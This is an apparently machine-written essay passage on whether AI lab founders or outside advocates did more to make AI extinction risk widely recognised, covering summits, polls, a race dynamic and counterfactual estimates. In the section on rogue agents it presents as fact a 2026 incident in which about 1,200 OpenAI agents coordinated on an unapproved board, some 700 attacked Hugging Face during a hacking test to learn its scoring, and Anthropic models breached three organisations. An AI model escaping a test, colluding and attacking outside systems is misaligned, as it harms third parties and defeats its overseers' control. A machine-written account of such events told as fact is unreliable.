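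On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a charity in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis, Legg, Altman, Dario Amodei, Hinton and Bengio signed it. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* also lists Daniela Amodei and DeepMind's Lila Ibrahim as signatories. According to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), more than 350 people signed.

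The charity had made the sentence short enough that people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign it. It helped that an outsider organized the warning, because competing companies had not managed to issue one together. But reporters put the story on front pages because the people building AI had said it might kill everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that many of the experts who signed were independent of industry. This mattered because cynics could call a warning from AI companies an advertisement for the power of their products. The statement didn't ask the companies to slow down, however, or commit them to any particular safeguard.

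Eight days later Britain announced that it would host an international summit, which took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Altman, Hassabis and Musk came, as did several of the people who had been warning about AI from outside the companies. Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and of the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", partly because of problems controlling it. Britain set up an institute to test advanced models and commissioned a scientific report on AI safety, led by Bengio, which the other countries at the summit agreed to support.

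Seven years before the Bletchley summit, the White House had told officials they did not need to address concerns about dangerous AI. Ministers would very probably not have come to Bletchley without ChatGPT, since Bostrom's arguments had been in print for nine years and Sunak had been in office only a year. ChatGPT could equally have led to a summit about cheating in schools or lost jobs, but warnings from AI builders and advocates put catastrophe on the agenda.

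Governments lost interest faster than researchers did. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same month. Officials had still seen no catastrophe, and finance ministers wanted to attract the enormous sums that AI companies were spending.

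Some officials stayed worried. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reported that most of those surveyed expected something like AGI within a few years, and a sizeable minority feared that humans would lose control of it. The sample is too small to show much about governments in general, but the respondents were practitioners rather than activists.

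The UN Security Council first discussed AI in July 2023, when it heard from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and a Chinese academic. On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei briefed the Council and, according to the Associated Press, warned its members about the risks of the technology their own companies were making. By then, the Council was consulting the people who built AI about its dangers. The Council can impose sanctions and authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can block a decision, and two of them, the United States and China, lead the world in AI development.

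### The public

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was a difficult book for a bestseller. Musk, who had been an investor in DeepMind until Google bought it in January 2014, helped publicize the book. That August he recommended it to his Twitter followers and told them that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes." Stephen Hawking had already co-signed a newspaper article with three other scientists, including Russell, warning that creating AI might be both the biggest event in human history and the last. In December Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Many more people read these remarks than read Bostrom, who had spent years working out the idea behind them.

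Pollsters started asking about the danger too late to measure the book's effect on public opinion. In 2015, soon after the Puerto Rico letter, Monmouth University found that 44 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten the existence of the human race, but nobody had asked a comparable question in 2013. Many of those who were worried may have been thinking of films, and might have given the same answer at any time since *The Terminator* came out in 1984.

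Ethan Fast and Horvitz, who had convened the 2009 panel, examined New York Times articles from the 30 years up to 2016. They found that coverage of AI had increased sharply since 2009 and was consistently more hopeful than gloomy, though worries about losing control of AI had become more common towards the end of the period. The increase therefore began before Bostrom's book and well before AlphaGo, mostly because AI had started to work.

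AlphaGo's match drew a vast audience, but it was presented as a contest, and a program that wins at a board game doesn't look dangerous. Grace's 2016 survey got less attention than the match from the public but more from people interested in research. AI Impacts says the paper reporting it was the 16th most discussed academic paper in the world in 2017. Newspapers liked the survey because it gave dates when machines would drive lorries and write bestsellers.

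In Monmouth's polls, the share of people worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence rose from 44 to 55 per cent over the eight years to January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. Hinton's warnings after leaving Google, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came later, so they can't explain the rise. ChatGPT may have contributed, but so may other events during those eight years.

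The Pew Research Center asked a broader question more often. In December 2022, 38 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, almost the same as a year earlier. By August 2023 it was 52 per cent, the largest jump in the series. ChatGPT was only a few weeks old at the time of the December poll, so many people probably hadn't tried it. Over the next eight months tens of millions did, and in the same period Hinton resigned, Altman testified to the Senate and the lab heads signed a one-sentence statement about extinction. It is impossible to say how much of the increase came from using ChatGPT and how much from hearing the warnings. Pew's question also covers jobs and privacy, which worry more people than extinction does.

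Public concern stayed high after the news stories faded. When the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults in the United States in October 2025, 53 per cent of them considered the destruction of humanity by AI at least somewhat likely, and 63 per cent thought people would probably lose the ability to control AI as it advanced. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) contrasts these answers with another result from the same poll, that 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. It discusses what it means to believe AI is this dangerous and keep using it.

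The public's belief that AI could cause human extinction may not be very strong. It is easy to tell a pollster that something is "somewhat likely", and few people who really expected AI to kill them would use it to draft their emails. Researchers, who know much more about AI, typically put the chance at 5 or 10 per cent. Members of the public who do think hard about the danger are also unrepresentative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that before an event at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or something similar at about 50 per cent, so the speakers had few sceptics to persuade.

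### Rogue agents and calls to slow down

From about autumn 2024 until summer 2026, the "doomers" mostly seemed to be losing the argument, according to a Bloomberg article relayed by the Greek news site Insider.gr. Investors and politicians were more interested in what AI could do for the economy. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, and the researchers running the test did not know the attack was happening.

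METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. This was reward hacking on a much larger scale than the example in *Concrete Problems* of a cleaning robot that switches off its own camera. Anthropic soon disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests.

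OpenAI's accidental loss of control over hundreds of agents for a few days gave advocates a real example of something like what they had been describing since the 2000s. Until then, opponents had been able to answer that it had never happened. Nobody died, and the incident fell far short of extinction.

Staff at the labs were the first to ask for help. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies, including senior executives, published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if it became necessary. Information Age's *Superhuman AI agents are actively stealing your data* reported that the employees had begged for a slowdown, which overstates their request. In the passage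 it quotes, they said that society "may need the option to buy time" and that the means to do so didn't exist.

Jacob Coxon, 27, went much further on 8 September. After three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, he resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Altman's 2023 testimony before Blumenthal would fit that description.

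Evan Hubinger, who still worked on safety at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent was "not an unreasonable estimate", but said nobody knew how to work it out. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

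Legg had given Kruel comparable odds in 2011, but hardly anyone outside LessWrong noticed. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) observed that developers had debated such things for decades, but that that week's argument had caught the attention of many non-experts. It explained the danger by describing the swarm of 700 agents. The attack two months earlier probably brought Coxon's warning a larger audience. People like Coxon also explained why the attack worried them, and without that explanation it might have looked like an ordinary computer crime.

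The AI labs were also asking others to slow them down. Altman told his staff that he was open to slowing down, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay asking for slower development and for independent evaluators inside the companies. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote about "self-sovereign" agents that might earn money, buy computing power and spread across networks. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying that a real loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act".

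The Trump administration declined, saying "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause." The White House Accord that followed on 29 September was voluntary. The administration had plainly heard the warning, but it was more afraid of losing the race. OpenAI's founders had reasoned in nearly the same way about Google when they set up the organization in 2015.

Sceptics are more convincing when they question the science behind the warnings than when they call them marketing, a charge that is hard to make against someone who has just quit. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, said that scientific claims have to be open to disproof and that these resembled religious arguments. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science,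 thought it would be very hard for a machine to design and spread a virus that killed everybody, because biological parts don't simply snap together. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents can get out of a test, but not that they could do anything like what Xing described.

It is also unclear how many ordinary people changed their minds. Nine months before the attack, a majority of Americans had already told YouGov that AI would probably destroy humanity. According to NDTV, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that 83 per cent of Americans wanted to regulate or slow the development of AI. In the same poll, 65 per cent thought American companies should control their pace even if China didn't agree to. The second figure is more striking, because those respondents disagreed with the administration's main objection. But polls by campaign groups often get the answers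 those groups want.

AI researchers' views may have shifted more. In Grace's December 2024 survey, 34 per cent thought slower global progress would be best over the next five years, the same share as wanted it faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between their results does not measure how far opinion shifted.

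## Whether the founders did more than the outside advocates

By 2026, people who feared AI had been building it for sixteen years, and observers still disagreed about whether this had helped. The founders' defenders say only insiders could have made companies and governments listen. Others give more credit to the advocates who taught the founders to worry. Yudkowsky and many critics of the industry think the founders did more harm than good, though they have different harms in mind.

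### The case for the builders

Musk argued for building AI when he launched xAI in July 2023, four months after signing a letter that asked laboratories to pause. *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) quotes him as saying that AGI seemed to be coming anyway, so one could "either be a spectator or a participant", and that a spectator couldn't do much to influence the outcome.

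Participants do have advantages. People take a warning more seriously when it comes from someone who understands the technology and would normally profit from denying the danger. Companies can also pay for research on a scale that charities can't. DeepMind's staff costs for 2017 alone were more than fifty times Open Philanthropy's three-year grant to MIRI. Founders can also refuse a deal, as DeepMind's could have done in 2014 if they disliked Google's plans, while an outside advocate with the same objection could write an essay about it.

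Musk's own record doesn't fit his argument well. His tweets about *Superintelligence* and his $10m for safety research were two of the things that most helped to get AI risk recognized, and both came after he had stopped being an investor in DeepMind and before he helped start OpenAI. His fame and money mattered more than his participation in the industry. People took Hinton's warning seriously because of what he had built, but he didn't feel free to give it until he had left Google.

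The founders' defenders also can't credit them with all of ChatGPT's effects, because a chatbot with the same abilities would have startled ministers whoever had made it. The founders added a willingness to say that their product might lead to something terrible. Yann LeCun, who set up Facebook's AI laboratory and shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed talk of extinction. If his laboratory had released the first popular chatbot, the guests at Downing Street might have told Sunak not to worry.

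Insiders often keep quiet to protect their access. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that people working on AI safety gave Altman and Amodei the benefit of the doubt for years because they were afraid to criticise anyone powerful. The researcher recently reread an old forum post on the subject and found that they had downvoted it, probably for fear of alienating OpenAI, though nobody at the company had asked them to.

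### The case for the advocates

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. According to Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), he said Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funding when hardly any respectable person would discuss the subject, and was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He added that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

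Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, but he had no other obvious reason to exaggerate what OpenAI owed to one of its fiercest critics. His claim about DeepMind is correct, but the one about OpenAI is harder to check. When Altman first proposed the laboratory to Musk, in May 2015, he gave Google as the reason and did not mention Yudkowsky. But he had recently been recommending Bostrom's book, which drew on Yudkowsky's ideas, and the head of Yudkowsky's institute had read drafts of Altman's essays.

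Altman was also praising Yudkowsky for something Yudkowsky regretted, making people want to build AGI. That effect was hard to separate from making people afraid of AGI, because anyone who argued that it could end the world was also arguing that it was possible and would be immensely powerful.

Émile Torres, the philosopher and historian who wrote the Salon article, found earlier links. In 2001 Yudkowsky set up a mailing list called SL4, whose topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity". Legg posted to it, so he was probably familiar with Yudkowsky's ideas long before he finished his thesis in 2008. Yudkowsky's blog posts later convinced Tallinn that AI could be dangerous. In 2014 Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the charity that organised the Puerto Rico conference and published the pause letter. He also led Anthropic's first large funding round, contributing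 $25m of the $124m raised.

Torres lists these connections as an accusation, but they are also good evidence that the advocates mattered. Hassabis would probably have built game-playing programs anyway, but without people like Legg, who had been reading Yudkowsky for years, he might have thought of them purely as science.

The advocates were much worse at reaching people outside their own circle. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes years of discussion among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could get meetings with, while the public heard little. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that people worried about AI built their own intellectual world, escaping the burdens of academic life but perhaps losing some of its strengths. One is that scientists in other fields feel obliged to answer what appears in their journals.

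TIME (2023) reports that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new mission for MIRI, "Death With Dignity", and put humanity's chance of survival at 0 per cent. TIME says this wasn't an April Fools' joke. ChatGPT came out eight months later, and within a year of that, 28 countries had signed the Bletchley declaration. If the best-known advocate gave up just before governments began to listen, something besides advocacy probably made them listen. But the argument they then heard was largely one he had been making for two decades.

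### Whether the founders started a race

Yudkowsky has written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". A commenter on *What just happened?* recalls him saying in an interview, "I did my crying in 2015". That year he had seen a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among the people who would decide how AI developed, and he thinks OpenAI destroyed it by turning AGI into something people wanted to own first.

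Hassabis had his own reasons for resenting OpenAI. He had hoped to bring the best researchers together in a single team, and Mallaby, whom Millicosm quotes, compares OpenAI's founding to the serpent's arrival in the Garden of Eden. Hassabis's plan might not have lasted, though, because the team would have belonged to Google, and he spent six years failing to get Google to share control.

The race argument doesn't require anybody to be wicked. Like Dr. Good in Scott Alexander's story, a laboratory with a close rival may lose if it stops to test, and it has to guess what the rival is about to do. According to Mallaby, as Millicosm retells it, OpenAI guessed wrong in 2022 and released ChatGPT rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. AI companies had been fairly cautious about new models until then, but afterwards, Mallaby writes, "the incentives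 for gradualism crumbled."

People who worried about safety founded both DeepMind and OpenAI. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby told Mounk that this kept happening: OpenAI was meant to be safer than DeepMind, Anthropic was meant to be safer than OpenAI, and even xAI's founder had been warning about AI since 2012. Each founder may have been right about the previous laboratory, but there were still four laboratories racing instead of one.

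Safety researchers also did some of the work that sped up the race. *What just happened?* describes how Amodei led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 chips and justified larger models partly by saying that safety research needed them. At OpenAI, John Schulman worked on WebGPT, a model that could search the internet. He presented it as a safety project because a model that can look things up should say fewer false things. ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. Schulman's reasons were plausible, but a company interested only in profit could have done the same work.

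Some researchers argued that speeding AI up now would make it safer later. If everyone held back for ten years while computers kept improving, the first person to resume could use all the spare computing power at once, and AI might advance before anybody could react. Paul Christiano therefore preferred a world in which training a transformative system costs $10bn to one in which it costs $1bn, because high costs slow people down. *What just happened?* objects that people used this argument to defend speeding up nearly everything, including algorithms, investment and public interest, which left only the supply of chips to slow progress. Some people from the same circles then began investing in chips.

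In 2021 Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30m, repeated a suggestion by the scientist Michael Nielsen that one of the biggest effects of concern about dangerous AI had been to create DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger wasn't sure Nielsen was right, but he complained that people in effective altruism had hardly discussed the idea. Torres thinks there probably wouldn't be an AGI race without the "doomers".

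Large companies would have competed over AI even if nobody had ever worried about it, because neural networks were improving and computers were getting cheaper. Google started its Brain team in 2011 and bought Hinton's small company in 2013, and Facebook opened its laboratory under LeCun that December. None of this depended on Yudkowsky. In 2017 researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. One of Yudkowsky's readers thought he should take some comfort in how things turned out, since AGI might otherwise have come from a bank or an ordinary technology company with no interest in safety.

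Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. Millicosm doubts it, partly because countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have agreed to limit nuclear weapons. He also notes that Altman and Musk set off the American race for reasons that had nothing to do with China. China did respond to that race, though. A commenter on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* reported that soon after ChatGPT came out, a professor at Peking University told a Communist Party conference that China should go all in to beat the United States to AGI. This is a second-hand account of one speech, but the reaction it describes resembles how governments responded to AlphaGo.

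The existence of Google Brain and Facebook shows that the founders didn't create the competition, but they may still have sped it up. Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT and did not release it to the public. It had a search business and a reputation to protect, which a small company did not. Even two or three more years of Google's caution would have given safety researchers more time.

"Someone else would have done it" is also a weaker excuse than it sounds when everyone uses it. The essay points out that by 2022 the most likely "someone else" was another group of researchers who said they were worried about safety and were making the same excuse about OpenAI.

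### Whether the warnings served the companies

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's team on AI ethics, argues in a paper with Torres that AGI's builders use words like "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability for systems that harm marginalized groups and concentrate power. They also argue that the ambition to build AGI has roots in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. The paper appears on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page run by Gebru's research institute, DAIR. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism.

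Even if this history is entirely right, the danger could still be real, because an idea with ugly origins can be true. Gebru and Torres also make a practical argument that doesn't depend on the history. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, so that safety procedures can be worked out for each one. Engineers can list the ways a program for reading X-rays might fail, but nobody can do that for a program that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres's position on whether to build AGI is close to that of Yudkowsky, whom Torres considers one of the main culprits.

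In *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao argues that OpenAI's mission helped it attract talent and money and dismiss objections, while staying vague enough for its leaders to reinterpret as they liked. Scott Rosenberg makes a milder version of the point in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024). He writes that the belief that AI will either save or destroy everyone may well be true, but it also puts the people who hold it at the centre of everything.

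In February 2023 Altman warned in a blog post that a badly aligned superintelligence could do "grievous harm to the world". In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander compared the post to an imaginary ExxonMobil statement promising to do everything environmentalists want as soon as climate change becomes a real threat. An environmentalist might appreciate the promise but still notice that the company was pumping oil.

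The dates make it hard to believe that the founders invented their fears as advertising. Legg wrote about a "nightmare scenario" in 2008, when it could only have hurt his career. Altman called superhuman AI the greatest threat to humanity before he proposed a laboratory. OpenAI left extinction out of its launch announcement, probably to avoid putting off recruits. By 2023, however, the same warning made AI products sound powerful and got their makers into meetings with prime ministers. Altman's proposal to license powerful models might also have burdened small competitors more than OpenAI.

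The founders may have been sincere in 2023 even though their warnings also served their interests. Their actions when their fears and interests conflicted are more revealing. Altman dropped his support for licensing once it looked likely to slow his company down. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, which must have been expensive, but only after its agents had attacked another company.

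Funding can also make some beliefs more prominent than others without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a hundred people read Yudkowsky in 2010 and were equally frightened, and some wrote essays because they decided nobody should build AGI, while others looked for investors because they decided to build it first. Ten years later, the second group would have nearly all the money and most of the journalists' attention. Even if all hundred were sincere, the public would have heard mainly from those whose fear gave them a reason to start a company.

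Most people's motives were probably mixed. Jasmine Sun, a writer who talks to people at the labs, described their reasoning to 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice. She said employees reason that Anthropic's rivals would carry on if it stopped, and that by staying they might make the product safer. They also think "might as well get my bag", meaning a share of the money. Mallaby reports that Bostrom asked Hinton why he did research he expected governments to abuse. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

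Mallaby is forgiving. He told Mounk that the founders are an enlarged version of everyone else, since people have always been both excited and frightened by technology and have gone ahead anyway. But someone who bought an early car mostly endangered himself and a few pedestrians, whereas the founders believed they were taking a risk on behalf of everyone, and very few people had agreed to it.

### What might have happened otherwise

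The estimates here are rough judgements of what would probably have happened if a single event in the 2010s had not. They assume that computers still got cheaper and that neural networks still worked as well as they did.

| Without | Recognition by 2017 | Recognition by 2023 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The introduction to Thiel in 2010 | Slightly weaker | Much the same if OpenAI still exists; otherwise much weaker | Low to moderate |
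| Conditions on the sale of DeepMind | Almost the same | Almost the same | High |
| OpenAI | Almost the same | Much weaker among governments and the public, slightly weaker among researchers | Moderate |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Weaker, especially among scientists and donors | Slightly weaker | Moderate |
| Yudkowsky | Much weaker | Weaker, especially inside the labs | Low |

Without the introduction to Thiel, DeepMind's founders would have needed another source for about 70 per cent of their first £2m. Salon suggests that the company might have started later or not at all. A later start is more likely, because large companies began to hire almost anyone who understood neural networks after Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a huge margin in 2012. There is perhaps a 75 per cent chance that Hassabis and Legg would have found a backer by the end of 2013.

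Starting DeepMind later could still have changed a lot, because Musk met Hassabis through Thiel's fund. Musk would probably have heard about the danger of AI by 2015 anyway, but he might not have wanted his own laboratory. Fortune (2023) describes OpenAI's non-profit structure as a response to Google's purchase of DeepMind and to the fear that Google's lead would become a monopoly. If DeepMind had still been small and independent in 2015, the chance that Altman and Musk would start OpenAI that year would have fallen to perhaps a half.

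Much less would have changed if DeepMind had been sold without its safety conditions. Altman and Musk were worried about Google owning DeepMind, not about the terms of the sale, and Musk had agreed to the new laboratory before the safety board first met. The founders would have lost one meeting at SpaceX and an Agreement that nobody outside could read, and newspapers would have joked less about robot overlords. The founders might have pressed Google for independence sooner if they hadn't believed they already had some protection. Winning those conditions was the most impressive thing any builder did for safety before 2015, but it hardly affected whether other people took the danger seriously.

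Suppose OpenAI had never been founded, because Altman never emailed Musk and Sutskever stayed at Google. The danger of AI would have been about as widely recognized in 2017, since few people outside the field had heard of OpenAI by then. Legg and Leike could have done similar work on human preferences at DeepMind. But later there would have been no ChatGPT and no Anthropic, and Google would have had less reason to hurry. The chance of an international summit like Bletchley by the end of 2023 would have been perhaps 15 per cent. Hinton might still have spoken out, since it was a Google model that impressed him, but Google might not have trained such a large model so early without GPT-3 to compete with.

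It wouldn't necessarily have been worse if people had started taking the danger seriously later, because the benefit depends on how long they then have before they must face it. If OpenAI brought both recognition of the danger and dangerous AI itself forward by three years, it gave people no extra time.

Bostrom's book was less necessary than its reputation suggests. Before it came out, Hawking and Russell had published their warning, Tallinn and others had founded the Future of Life Institute, and Musk had learned about the danger at his lunch with Hassabis. Without the book, the Puerto Rico conference would probably still have taken place (perhaps an 80 per cent chance), but scientists would have had no long, careful treatment of the subject to read first, and some would have stayed away.

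By 2023, even people who worked on AI safety relied less on Bostrom's reasoning. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, explains that he no longer finds the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, although he still considers AI safety a high priority. The book got people to look at the problem, and some of them found other reasons to worry about it.

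Removing Yudkowsky changes the most and is the hardest to think through, because it also removes the Singularity Institute, the Summit and LessWrong. The basic idea would still have been around, since Good had published it in 1965, Bostrom was writing about superintelligence by the late 1990s, and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in a widely read article in 2000 that robots might replace people. But Tallinn might never have become a donor, and the labs would have had far fewer recruits who had spent their student years arguing about unfriendly AI.

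Hinton and Bengio would probably have been alarmed by language models in 2023 even without Yudkowsky. But the chance that the heads of the leading labs would still have signed a statement about extinction that year is perhaps only one in three. If Altman was right that Yudkowsky had done the most to speed up AGI, however, language models would have come later without him.

### Whether the question makes sense

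The line between builders and advocates is not always clear. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that several overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and threats to human existence have merged into one, sustained by web forums, careers advice and shared research. Christiano wrote on LessWrong, worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR. Yudkowsky's institute had hoped to build friendly AI, and for some years its staff worked as advocates mainly because they didn't yet have the means to build it.

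Even if the two sides' contributions could be cleanly separated, giving one more credit wouldn't have to mean giving the other less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that warnings alone would have produced 20 units of recognition and impressive AI alone 10, but that together they produced 100. Taking away the warnings loses 90 units and taking away the AI loses 80, so the two sides could claim 170 units between them. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing such a total by averaging what each side adds when it comes first and when it comes second. The warnings get (20 + 90) / 2 = 55 and the AI gets (10 + 80) / 2 = 45. The result depends on the real numbers, which nobody knows, but the split will be fairly even whenever each side alone would have produced only a small part of what they produced together.

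Recognizing the danger also doesn't by itself reduce it. In 2026 the White House recognized the danger well enough to discuss it but still refused to slow down. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would have been 10 per cent without the founders' labs, and the race they sped up raised it to 12. The founders would then have done good overall only if the recognition they won led to precautions that cut the danger by more than a sixth. A cut of a fifth would bring it down to 9.6 per cent, but a cut of a tenth would leave it at 10.8, higher than if they had never started their labs.

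How much one values a careful founder depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Yudkowsky, quoted in Windows Central's *Experts are warning of AI's existential risks*, considers OpenAI's management "noticeably worse than the pack" and some of Anthropic's staff noticeably better. But he says these differences don't matter and the law should shut all the companies down. If any superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, he is right that it hardly matters who builds it.

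Mallaby thinks Yudkowsky greatly exaggerates the danger and is too optimistic about what governments could do. He told Mounk that more money for research could make AI safer, and that governments might get laboratories to set aside about 20 per cent of the cost of a large training run for safety research. In his view, a founder who spends that much on safety when a rival wouldn't has done something valuable, even if the two are racing.
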